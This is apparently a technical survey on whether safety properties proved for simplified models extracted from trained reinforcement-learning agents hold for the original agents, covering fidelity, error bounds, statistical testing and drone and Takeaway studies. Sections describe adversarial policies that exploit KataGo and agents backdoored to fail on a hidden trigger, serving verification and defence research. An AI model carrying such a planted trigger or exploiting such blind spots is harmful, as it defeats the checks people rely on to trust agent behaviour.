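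*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly use a related method. They remove the features or states that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls, counting a larger fall as higher fidelity. The Takeaway studies instead define fidelity as the share of matching actions, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

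An extracted model can also be compared with its agent on what lies behind each action. *xSRL* (2024) explains an agent with a graph of its behaviour and scores the graph separately on the action, on which of the agent's policies made the decision, and on two internal estimates, one for risk and one for the task. Its best score for actions was 63.4%, from about 2,000 time steps of play. The trained takers learn a value for each of their four actions, so one could check whether the action with the second-highest value is also the one the extracted model would choose if its first choice were unavailable. Agreement would not show that the model and the taker reason alike, but the check would use information that fidelity does not include.

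### What a single score hides

A simple model can closely match a learned model's predictions and still be much less accurate on the real task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained neural networks to predict numbers, then fitted a linear model to each network's predictions. He scored every model with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On medical insurance costs, the linear model matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, while the linear model scored 0.67. A linear model fitted directly to the actual costs scored 0.78, so fitting to the network's predictions instead made the linear model less accurate.

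That gap looks suspiciously large. If all four figures describe the same data, a linear correction would remove about 85% of the network's squared error and raise its R² to about 0.98, and it would be very odd for training to leave so much correctable error. The broader point doesn't depend on this case, though, because Otero and colleagues found much the same in Takeaway, where the extracted takers were slower than takers that simply used the expert's ranking.

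Eshbaugh found a different problem using California house prices. He trained on the middle 80% of incomes and tested on the extremes as well. The copy's fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle and among the highest incomes, but only 0.29 among the lowest. It predicted prices worse than the network in the middle but better among the highest incomes, because the network did badly there.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the extracted model. Someone who wants to replace the trained takers should care mainly about how well the model plays, but someone who wants to understand them needs a model that also reproduces their mistakes. Fidelity is the right kind of measure for understanding them, though it needs to be broken down.

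Each Takeaway score covers a single taker, so the scores do not determine how often all three models match their agents at once. If each study measured its three takers in the same states, all three matched in somewhere between 38% and 68% of those states for Kazhdan's models, and between 37% and 41% for Otero's. Subagdja and Tan, who introduced a method for explaining trained teams in 2026, object that most explanations cover the decisions of individual agents and overlook joint strategies and coordination over time. *MAVIPER* extracts decision trees instead of rankings from trained teams, but scoring each tree separately would still not determine how often all the trees match at once.

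Fidelity also gives most weight to the most common situations. Takers make decisions at regular intervals, so a 30-second match contributes six times as many states as a 5-second one, and long standoffs can dominate the score. The score counts every mismatch equally, even though marking K3 instead of K4 may make no difference when the two stand close together, while failing to tackle can let K1 keep the ball.

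For a property about tackling, the relevant states are those in which the taker is nearest to K1. If these make up a tenth of the taker's states, its model could predict the wrong action in every one of them and still have a fidelity of 0.90. Neither study reports fidelity for these states alone, although it could be calculated from the recorded trajectories.

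## What a proof about the extracted model implies for the original agent

For taker 1 in the study by Kazhdan and colleagues, the argument from the extracted model to the trained agent would run like this:

1. In every state where taker 1 is nearest to K1, the extracted model tackles.
2. The extracted model and the trained taker choose the same action in 86% of sampled states.
3. Therefore, in every state where taker 1 is nearest to K1, the trained taker tackles.

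The proof from the ranking establishes the first statement, and the recorded matches support the second. The third would not follow even if the fidelity were 100%, because it covers infinitely many states and only finitely many were recorded. Suppose the trained taker acts as the model does except when K2, K3 and K4 are all within two units of one another, when it never tackles. If that formation never came up in the recorded matches, the model has 100% fidelity and the proof about it is correct, but the claim about the taker is false.

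Strengthening the second statement, so that the model and the taker agree in every state where the taker is nearest to K1, would make the argument circular. The model always tackles in those states, so assuming that the taker agrees with it there is the same as assuming the conclusion, that the taker tackles. Establishing the stronger statement would take a proof about the trained taker itself.

Kazhdan and colleagues have a more modest intuition, that statistical properties of the agent should appear in the extracted model if fidelity is high enough. This is correct for the frequency of an action, and the same inference works from the model to the agent. If the two policies differ in a share e of some set of states, then the the shares of that set in which the taker and the model tackle differ by at most e. A proof about every state of the model can therefore support a claim about most states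 of the agent, with exceptions in at most a share e of the set.

### A bound for single decisions

Let e be the share of states in which the agent and the model choose differently, which is one minus the fidelity. Let q be the share of states in which the heuristic applies, meaning that its condition holds and there is no exception. The model follows the heuristic in every state where it applies, so the agent can break the heuristic only in states where it differs from the model. The agent therefore breaks the heuristic in at most a share e of all states, and in at most e/q of the states where the heuristic applies.

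With 99% fidelity (e = 0.01) and a heuristic that applies in 10% of states (q = 0.1), the agent can break the heuristic in up to 10% of the states where it applies. The table gives the bound for the three takers of Kazhdan and colleagues at several values of q, because they did not publish how often each taker was nearest to K1.

| Taker | e | Limit on violations if q = 0.1 | If q = 1/3 | If q = 1/2 |
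|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | none | 42% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.32 | none | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.16 | none | 48% | 32% |

For taker 2 at q = 0.1, e/q is 3.2, or 320%, and a limit above 100% guarantees nothing. One taker is always nearest, so q averages 1/3 across the team. At q = 1/3, taker 2 might tackle only 4% of the time when it should. If all three scores come from the same states, the three proofs and scores together guarantee that the nearest taker tackles in at least 38% of those states.

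No better bound follows from e and q alone, since all the disagreements could fall in states where the heuristic applies. But counting the recorded states in which the taker was nearest to K1 and did not follow the heuristic gives the exact answer. That count needs neither the extracted model nor the proof, so they add nothing for a single heuristic of this kind.

### A bound for whole runs

A property such as "no two drones ever collide" concerns a whole run of H steps. We can compare the agent with the model through a coupling, in which both start from the same state and the same random numbers drive the environment. As long as the two policies choose the same actions, the two runs are identical. So if the agent's run breaks the property, either the model's run breaks it too or the policies chose different actions at some step.

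The chance that they first differ at a given step is no greater than the disagreement rate at that step on the agent's own runs. Adding these rates over H steps gives H times their average, e. Therefore:

agent's chance of a violation ≤ model's chance of a violation + H × e.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) states this bound for simulated drones whose neural networks were copied into decision trees. With the paper's values of e = 0.021 and H = 200, the added term is 4.2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no information, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous. Keeping the added risk to 1% over 200 steps would require e to be at most 0.00005, a fidelity of 99.995%.

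Their formula contains a single policy, although they fitted a separate tree to each drone. The team's run matches the model's only while every drone agrees with its own tree, so the disagreement rates add up across the team. For five drones with a disagreement rate of 0.021 each, the added term is 21. Keeping the added risk to 1% would require every tree to have a fidelity of 99.999%.

Takeaway matches are shorter but the fidelity is lower. If takers decide every half second, as in Gao and Toni's experiments, the trained takers' average match of 9.55 seconds contains about 19 decisions. The three disagreement rates add up to 0.62 per decision, or about 12 disagreements per match. (When runs differ in length, the average number of decisions takes the place of H.)

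The bound is loose partly because it counts a run with 50 disagreements 50 times, although only the first one matters. How much this overcounting matters for a single drone that averages 4.2 disagreements per run depends on whether the disagreements cluster. If they occurred independently at each step, 98.6% of runs would contain at least one, but if they came in groups of 84, only 5% of runs would.

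It is therefore better to measure d, the share of runs in which the policies disagree at least once. The agent's chance of a violation is at most the model's plus d, with no factor of H. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a version of this for rewards, and also proves that d is the same on the agent's runs as on the model's. For policies that pick one action per state, this is because any run without a disagreement is one that both policies would produce.

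About 300 independent runs without a single disagreement would show, with 95% confidence, that d is at most 1%. Without any model, 300 runs of the agent without a collision would show with the same confidence that its collision rate is at most 1%. But a bound on d covers every property that anyone proves about the model, including properties nobody had in mind when recording the runs. None of the extracted models described so far comes close to passing this test.

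### The connection to imitation learning

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert from recorded behaviour. Here, the extracted model is the learner and the original agent is the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that standard statistical guarantees fail in this setting because the learner's choices affect which states it meets next. If each step has a loss between 0 and 1, a learner that errs in a share e of the expert's states can accumulate up to H²e more loss than the expert over a run of H steps. This is because the chance of ever leaving the expert's path is at most H × e, and the loss after leaving it is at most H. A safety violation counts once per run, however long the run is, so the factor of H for later losses drops out and the previous subsection's bound of H × e remains.

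Errors can compound like this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program errs 2.1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it makes 4.2 mistakes over 200 items. When it has to rely on its own previous output, one mistake can make the next predictions wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. In that case, the paper's formula gives about 89 mistakes. This may partly explain why the takers extracted by Otero and colleagues were so much slower than the originals.

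For a guarantee about the original agent, the situation is more favourable. Imitation learning has the problem that the record contains the expert's states while the learner is the one that will run. Here the agent that will run is the one that produced the record. This makes it possible to borrow another theorem from Ross and colleagues, with the roles swapped. It concerns errors that researchers measure on the states of the policy that actually runs, and it assumes that the other policy could recover from them. Let u be the most that a single different action can add to the chance of a violation if the extracted model makes every decision after it. Then:

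agent's chance of a violation ≤ model's chance of a violation + u × H × e.

For the drone figures, keeping the added risk to 1% requires u to be at most about 0.0024. Only the extracted model and the environment determine u, so a model checker could in principle compute it. But u has to cover the worst state the agent visits. When two drones are side by side, one wrong move can cause a collision outright, which makes u equal to 1 and brings back the original bound.

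The proof by Ross and colleagues adds up the damage from each disagreement separately, and u is only a convenient upper limit. Knowing the damage from each disagreement would give a much better estimate, but a list of recorded states and actions doesn't contain that information. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to interact with the environment to find out which of its mistakes do serious damage.

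In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens to the whole run when no available model matches the original, which is usually the case for extracted rankings. They measure the squared distance between the distributions of runs under the fitted model and under the original. In some cases, the best available model has a small distance that doesn't depend on the run length H, but fitting step by step selects a different model whose distance grows in proportion to H until it reaches a ceiling. They prove that any method based on adding up losses at individual steps can suffer this growth. Unlimited computation would avoid it, but they show that for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can come close to avoiding it, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

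MARLeME does not minimise a loss, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but there is no obvious reason why it should do better. By contrast, Foster and colleagues show that a standard fitting method can avoid the growth with H if the available models include the original policy. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not increase with longer runs. Enlarging the argument set until it can express the agent's policy may therefore matter more for long runs than collecting more matches.

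All of this assumes a short list of possible actions. If an action is a number, such as a steering angle, a copy almost never matches it exactly, so the two runs separate at the first step. We then need to know how far apart they drift. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs examples in which an early error can grow by a factor of 17/16 at each step, doubling about every 11 steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

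### What the sample has to be like

The bounds use the disagreement rate among the states that the agent will encounter in use. The best estimate of this rate comes from a record of the agent's own runs under the same conditions. A sample of random positions on the field is unsuitable because most of them never occur in a match. A record from training is also unsuitable because the taker was still making random moves to explore. The record should also be separate from the one used to extract the model.

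If the conditions differ somewhat, the bounds can still hold in a weaker form. If no kind of state is more than k times as common in use as in the record, the disagreement rate in use is at most k × e. The bound for single decisions is the special case k = 1/q, because restricting attention to states where the heuristic applies makes each of them 1/q times as common. If states occur in use that are missing from the record, no value of k is large enough.

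Recorded states are not independent. A taker that stays on K4 for three seconds while its model tackles produces six disagreements, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Foster and colleagues cite the same dependence to explain why longer runs do not automatically give a learner more information. In 1,000 Takeaway matches, each taker makes about 19,000 decisions. If these were independent, the margin of error on taker 1's disagreement rate of 0.14 would be about half a percentage point. If the taker agreed or disagreed with its model for whole matches at a time, the margin would be about two points. The true margin lies between the two, and researchers can estimate it by treating each match as one observation.

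Two points hardly matter when e is 0.14, but they would matter a great deal to anyone trying to show that e is below 0.00005.

For the guarantee to carry over, the agent and its environment also have to stay the same. A taker that continues learning after the recording may soon have a different policy. New keepers, a larger field or noisier sensors can change which states occur, even if the taker's policy does not change. Farooq and Iqbal restrict their guarantees to drones that start at random positions, as in training, and exclude starts where the drones are clustered.

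### Opponents who look for the exceptions

An opponent can also change the conditions deliberately. One who finds a state in which the agent blunders has an incentive to bring it about as often as possible. A mistake that occurs in one in a million ordinary matches could then occur in nearly every match.

This happened to KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games. They won by luring KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts learned to do the same without help from a computer.

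The main trick relies on KataGo misjudging a group of stones that forms a ring. A model extracted from KataGo's ordinary games would have been based on very little data about such positions. It could have scored extremely well on matching KataGo's moves and still have played these positions correctly. Someone could then have proved that the model never loses a group this way, even though KataGo does.

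Fixing the known failures did not solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. A new opponent beat the resulting program in 91% of games with an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. For the second defence, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat almost all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games. The third defence, a program with a different type of neural network, had the same weakness with rings.

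The nine rounds are the most worrying result for someone verifying an extracted model. The defender trained on far more varied data than ordinary matches would provide, and the next opponent still found a new weakness. A fidelity score computed from recorded matches against all the earlier attackers would not have covered that weakness either.

Takeaway has avoided opponents that exploit the takers' failures only because its keepers follow a fixed program. Keepers that learned to prolong the match would be rewarded for finding formations in which the nearest taker fails to tackle, whether or not the extracted model tackles there.

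### Agents with a hidden trigger

An attacker who can tamper with training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) study agents trained to act normally until a trigger appears, and then to fail. The trigger can be a sequence of moves by an opponent. The paper describes such an agent as combining a good policy for ordinary states with a failing policy for triggered states.

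Methods for exposing tampered agents were tested in a race between two simulated bodies, either humanoid or four-legged, and in a simulated mobile phone network. Each method had 500 attempts of up to 1,000 episodes each. The table shows how often an attempt found a trigger.

| Method | Humanoid | Four-legged | Phone network, hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves by the opponent | 3% | 59% | 1.5% |
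| Guided search (Plan2Cleanse) | 99.7% | 94.6% | 73.5% |

Ordinary play was the control condition, so the zeros in the first row were expected. That row is the important one for model extraction because the record contains only ordinary play. A model fitted to that record describes only the good policy. Its fidelity could be 100% over hundreds of thousands of episodes, and every theorem about it could be correct, while the agent still fails as soon as an opponent makes the right moves.

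The argument sets used so far would add to the problem because their conditions refer only to the players' current positions. No ranking of these arguments could represent a failure triggered by a particular sequence of opponent actions. Even if the recorded play happened to include that sequence, the only sign of the failure would be a slightly lower fidelity score.

Guided search does much better because it looks for whatever makes the agent perform badly. It still missed the trigger in about a quarter of attempts in the hardest case, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare triggers. An unsuccessful search is evidence that an agent has no trigger, but it does not justify a claim about every state.

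### When the extracted model breaks the property

A violation in the extracted model does not prove that the agent has the same fault. In the earlier hand-built counterexample, taker 1's model from Otero and colleagues marks K4 instead of tackling, but the trained taker might tackle there. One can check by putting the players in the same positions and seeing which action it chooses.

If the trained taker tackles when the violation is replayed, the fault lies in the extraction. If it marks K4, that single state refutes the claim that it always tackles when nearest, however faithful the extracted model is. Extracted models are thus more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, because a proof about the model never establishes that the agent itself behaves as claimed.

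Fidelity is an average over states from real matches, whereas this state was chosen because it breaks the property. The fidelity of 0.99 therefore does not mean that the trained taker has a 99% chance of marking K4 in that position. If the trained taker never broke the heuristic, every violation a solver found in the model would be an error of the model.

The bound for single decisions also works in reverse, so frequent violations by the model can show that the agent often violates the heuristic too. If the model breaks the heuristic in a share v of the states where it applies, the agent breaks it in at least v − e/q of them. Suppose taker 1 is nearest to K1 in a tenth of all states and its model fails to tackle in half of those. With e = 0.01, the trained taker must fail to tackle in at least 40% of them. A high fidelity score can therefore help establish that an agent has a common fault,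 but not that it has no rare ones.

Violations that involve a whole run are harder to replay. The agent may choose a different action early on and never reach the state in which the model failed. It would then avoid this particular failure, but it could still reach that state in another run. Starting the agent just before the violation shows what it would do there, but not whether it would ever reach that point.

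Sometimes a property fails because of how often an outcome occurs across runs, rather than because of what happens in a particular run. The only way to tell whether the original agent fails too is then to measure it directly. Two of the 18 properties that Farooq and Iqbal checked failed for the decision trees. The trees captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%. The original networks did so in 48.2%, so they also failed, but by a smaller margin. The other property, that the drones take on different roles, reached 68.8% against a requirement of 75%. Farooq and Iqbal report no figure for the original networks, so only the trees may fail this property.

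## Testing whether verified properties hold in the original agent

The simplest way to test whether a verified property holds in the original agent is to run the agent and count violations. The tester needs a precise statement of the property, a reliable record of each run and a large number of runs, but doesn't need to know how the agent works.

### Running the test

The property must be about actions or outcomes, and it may need a deadline. A run can refute "every match ends within 60 seconds", but no finite run can refute "every match eventually ends", because a match still in progress could end later. The tester should decide on the deadline, the exceptions and the highest acceptable failure rate before seeing any results.

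The agent then plays with learning and exploratory moves switched off, from starting states not used in the extraction. Each run is one observation, and it counts as a failure if it contains at least one violation. The number of failures gives an estimate of the failure rate and a confidence interval around it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a procedure for testing agents whose inner workings are secret, recommends the exact Clopper–Pearson method for the interval. The usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable when failures are very rare or very common.

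The tester can compare this interval with the required rate and the rate a model checker computed for the extracted model. Suppose the requirement allows collisions in at most 1% of runs, the model's rate is 0.3%, and the agent collides in 60 of 10,000 runs. The 95% interval runs from about 0.46% to 0.77%. The agent meets the requirement, but the model's rate is too low, which is a reason to trust its other figures less.

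If the extracted model can also play, it and the original agent should start from the same random seeds. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses this design and concentrates on the seeds where only one of two systems fails, which is more direct than comparing their overall failure rates.

Whether a test finds violations also depends on how thorough it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough a trial's methods were before accepting that a drug had no side effects. Similarly, software that checks drones' positions once per second can miss a collision between checks.

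### How much a clean record supports

If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this chance is about 5%. After n runs without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 runs. More runs without a failure lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

| Failures in 10,000 runs | Observed rate | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
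|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 20 | 0.20% | 0.29% |

Failures greatly increase the number of runs needed. To show with 90% confidence that an agent fails in at most 5% of runs, GS and colleagues need 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 2,275 if 100 do. They suggest starting with a small number of runs and adding more only while the agent can still pass. This saves work, but it gives a bad agent extra chances to pass. An agent that fails in exactly 5% of runs has a 10% chance of completing 45 runs without failing. If a single failure extends the test to 77 runs, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 14.5%. The tester should either fix the number of runs in advance or use a stricter limit that allows for the extra chances.

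Testing many properties or conditions has a similar effect, because each interval has its own chance of being wrong. GS and colleagues correct for this when they test each agent under nine levels of noise. With the correction, if an agent has no failures in 10,000 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.04%, about twice the limit when only one level is tested.

A report of "0% failures" thus means little without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that even that number is hard to interpret unless the report explains how the testers chose the runs and what counted as a failure. For example, ten thousand repetitions of one task support a limit on the failure rate for that task, but not for the agent's work in general.

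The limit also applies only under the conditions tested. In the study by GS and colleagues, one simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and it failed in 2.9% of 10,000 runs. It failed in 3.0% when they added noise to its actions, 67% when they added the same level of noise to its sensors instead, and 68% when they added both.

### Verified trees and the networks behind them

Farooq and Iqbal made the kind of comparison described above, using decision trees rather than arguments. In their main experiment, five simulated drones on a 20 × 20 grid had 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stayed still or moved one square, and sent one of 128 possible messages to any nearby drones. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning made these choices.

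For each drone, the researchers fitted a decision tree to 100,000 recorded decisions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that leads to an action. The trees contained about 1,800 questions each and agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions not used in the fitting. Agreement was 78.2% when the questions could refer only to the drones' raw observations. The improvement came from features the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, so the result depends on expert knowledge much as an argument-based model does.

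They then translated the trees for PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. The whole team was too large to model at once, so PRISM checked two drones at a time. The sum of the collision probabilities for all ten pairs is an upper limit on the team's collision probability. But a pair's behaviour depends on the other three drones, which the model replaced with random processes based on 1,000 recorded runs. The model also sometimes replaced a tree's chosen action with a random one, to represent the tree's errors. PRISM's calculations are exact for this model, which is partly an estimate.

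The trees satisfied 16 of the 18 properties: all five for safety, five of six for liveness and six of seven for cooperation. They failed the two about capturing all the targets and taking on different roles. Farooq and Iqbal then measured six of the 18 properties in 10,000 episodes flown by the original networks.

| Property | Trees, from PRISM | Networks, measured | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
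|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Drones keep their distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| Team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| Team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

The trees and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety figures. This is far below the paper's worst-case bound, which was too weak to guarantee anything. Every difference in the table is larger than its margin of error, although the paper states that the differences lie within the 95% intervals. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the slight differences in behavior.

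In all six cases the trees did worse than the networks, so the verified figures were conservative. The random actions in the model explain part of the gap. Without them, the trees' collision rate falls to 0.25% and their boundary rate to 1.9%, and they keep their distance in 97.6% of episodes, which removes between half and two thirds of each safety difference. Nothing ensures that another team's trees would also do worse than its networks, and Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that they would.

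Percentage points can make a large error in a rare event look small. If the networks had collided in 0.9% of episodes, the difference would still have been 0.6 points, but the collision rate would have been three times PRISM's figure. The comparison also leaves out two safety properties, avoiding deadlock and staying in communication, so the conclusion that safety properties carry over is based on three of the five.

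Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on safety to the fact that only 7% of disagreements between the trees and networks occurred when a drone was within two squares of another. That low share is reassuring only if drones are often that close. If they are that close in just 1% of states, a tree chooses a different action from its network in about 15% of those states.

Two other results are inconsistent. One liveness property requires the team to capture at least three targets with 70% probability, and another requires it to capture all targets within 200 steps with 50% probability. There are only three targets and every property covers 200 steps, so both describe the same event. Yet the trees passed the 70% requirement and scored 43.8% on the other. At least one property must be defined differently in the program than in the paper.

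The other problem is that random processes stand in for neighbouring drones. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that this could add an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They conclude that the collision rate would stay well below 1%, although an error of 1.68 points would by itself take it above 1%. The 1.68-point estimate is probably too high, since 0.08 points appears to be the change they observed for a whole team. They expect that a more cautious method, which uses ranges of probabilities instead of single estimates, would raise the verified collision rate from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

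The study is good evidence that trees can predict the behaviour of these networks in the grid world where they trained. It is much weaker evidence about extracted rankings, because a tree with 1,800 questions can express far more than a ranking of 39 arguments, and the lowest fidelity among the extracted takers was 0.41. Farooq and Iqbal also fitted trees to two teams that used other methods of communication, with fidelities of 84.7% and 86.3%. These fidelities are closer to the scores in Takeaway, but the paper reports no measurements of the properties for those networks.

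### When the model checker finds nothing

Random runs are a poor way to find rare failures. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) follows model checking with a search aimed at dangerous states. The method first summarises an agent's recorded behaviour as a graph. Each node groups similar states, and each arrow shows how often the agent moved from one group to another. A learned estimate of future risk determines which nodes count as unsafe. The model checker Storm then tests whether the agent has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe node.

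If Storm finds no violation, Le and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive, because the recordings may have missed dangerous behaviour. They then search for violations by restarting the agent in the riskiest recorded states and letting it act. Whenever the agent reaches a state that resembles the recorded ones, the search alters that state to make it less similar to them. The search reports a violation when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

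Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks. The search found 94 in a maze and 86 in another navigation task. Le and colleagues then added a shield, which replaces risky actions with those of a more cautious policy. With the shield on, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the other. Le and colleagues were right not to conclude that an agent is safe because Storm finds no violations.

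These counts, such as 94 violations in 100 episodes, don't measure how often the agent would fail in ordinary runs, because the search chose risky starting points and changed states along the way. Some of the altered states may never occur in practice. The program also counts high estimated risk as a violation, whether or not the agent hits anything. Because the same risk estimate switches the shield on, counting actual collisions would be a better test of whether the shield works.

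When Storm finds a violation, Le and colleagues conclude "with certainty" that the agent is unsafe. This is too strong, because the graph can contain paths that the agent never takes. Suppose a maze has two similar-looking doorways, and the program puts both in one node. In one recorded run, the agent goes from the start through the first doorway to the goal. In another, it starts elsewhere, goes through the second doorway and hits a wall. The graph then contains a path from the first run's start to the wall, even if the agent never goes that way.

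The action shown in the graph also often differs from the agent's real action. The two matched in 83% of nodes in the navigation task, 51% in the maze and 37% in the insulin-dosing task. A reported violation may therefore come from an error in the graph or in the risk estimate.

A violation found in a model is certain to be possible in the agent only if the model includes nothing the agent cannot do. To rule out violations, the model must include everything the agent can do, though it may also include extra behaviour. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use models of this second kind in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* to check a simulated car's emergency braking. They count a case as verified if the model stays safe, and otherwise leave it open until another method settles it.

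Le and colleagues' claim of certainty requires the restrictive kind of model, but their proof that the whole procedure is unlikely to miss a violation assumes the inclusive kind. A graph built from merged states and a limited set of recordings is generally neither. Each violation Storm reports is a good candidate to replay on the agent, starting from a state that can really occur.

### What the extracted model is still needed for

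Farooq and Iqbal's 10,000 episodes are enough to show, without the trees or PRISM, that the original networks collide in fewer than 1% of episodes under the tested conditions. Testers can skip extracting the trees when they can easily run many episodes with the agent and the acceptable failure rate is not too low.

An extracted model is more useful for deciding what to test. If a dangerous position comes up once in 100,000 matches, there is about a 90% chance that it won't come up in 10,000 matches. A solver can use the extracted model to produce such a position directly, and the tester can then put the agent in it. A proof also covers positions that nobody thought of testing, though it holds only for the model.

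Researchers can also use the model to form hypotheses about why an agent fails. Farooq and Iqbal found that the role-related parts of their trees relied mostly on the distance to the nearest target. They concluded that the drones specialise opportunistically rather than by plan, and that giving each drone an assigned target might help. Researchers cannot confirm this explanation from the trees, but they could by retraining the networks with assigned targets.

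A model checker can also compute probabilities too small to measure by testing. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure, but PRISM can compute such a rate for a small model in minutes. However, the collision rates of the drones' trees and networks differed by one in a thousand, which is a million times that failure rate. A tiny probability computed for the model is therefore very little evidence about the agent unless the two agree almost perfectly.

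If the set of possible inputs is small enough, a program can check that the simpler model and the original agent agree on every input, and a proof about the simpler model then holds for the original on those inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses this approach for parts of language models. For a property of single decisions, the same program could check the original directly. For a property of whole runs, the simpler model may still be useful because a model checker can handle it more easily. But *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the model checker Storm can check a policy itself once someone has written a model of its environment, so even this advantage can disappear.

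### A test for Takeaway

There seems to be no published test of whether a property verified on an argument-based model also holds in the original agent. Kazhdan et al. and Otero et al. compared original and extracted takers, but only on how long matches lasted and whether the takers chose the same actions. Such a test would be fairly easy to run because the simulator and the learning method are public.

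"Tackle the ball if you are the closest taker" is a good property to start with. The proof predicts no violations by any of Kazhdan's three takers or by Otero's taker 2, while the counterexamples predict violations by Otero's takers 1 and 3. Otero's taker 2 is the most interesting case because the proof covers its model, but that model has very low fidelity.

The trained takers would play 1,000 new matches with learning switched off. At each decision point, the program would record the players' true positions, the distances each taker perceives, and the chosen actions. A match counts as a failure for taker 1 if, at any decision point, taker 1 perceives itself as nearest to K1 and does not tackle. Repeating the count with the true positions would show how many further failures come from faulty perception.

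A thousand matches would estimate the share of failed matches to within about three percentage points. If none failed, the upper confidence limit on that share would be 0.3%, and it might be worth playing another 10,000 matches, about 27 hours of simulated play. The tester should also report the share of individual decisions that break the rule, with a confidence interval that treats each match as one observation.

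The tester can also check the takers' actions without running a game. A trained taker's choice depends only on its inputs, so a program can calculate the inputs for any position and look up the action. It could start with the positions that refuted the heuristic for Otero's taker 1. It could then go through the 46,656 patterns of applicable arguments in which taker 1 is nearest to K1, using a solver to find several positions for each pattern that is geometrically possible. Even if the taker tackled in every position tried, this would not prove that it always tackles, because its action may vary between positions with the same pattern.

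One team has only three takers, which is too few to show how transfer depends on fidelity. Training ten teams would provide 30. For each taker, the tester could compare the extracted model's failure rate with the trained taker's, and see whether the gap shrinks as fidelity rises in the states where the taker is nearest to K1. If it does, low fidelity in those states would be a useful warning sign for future models, even if overall fidelity turns out to be useless.

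The matches should also be played on fields of different sizes. The tackling proof holds on any field because it depends only on which taker is nearest, but the trained takers learned on a 40 × 40 field. They beat takers that used the expert's ranking at that size, but on a 60 × 60 field they took 14.99 seconds, compared with 13.27 for the takers using the expert's ranking. A gap between the proof and the agents' behaviour may therefore be easiest to find on a large field.

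## Getting a guarantee for the agent that is deployed

Tests of a trained agent can show that violations are rare, but a guarantee for every state requires a proof about the deployed policy. One approach is to change the deployed policy by using the extracted model instead, learning a ranking from the start, or adding a program that overrides the agent. Another is to keep the trained agent and either verify it directly or prove that the extracted model is identical to it.

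### Deploying the extracted model

The tackling proof applies to the deployed takers if the extracted ranking controls them. However, both teams of extracted takers took longer than the originals to win the ball. A better extraction method can reduce this delay.

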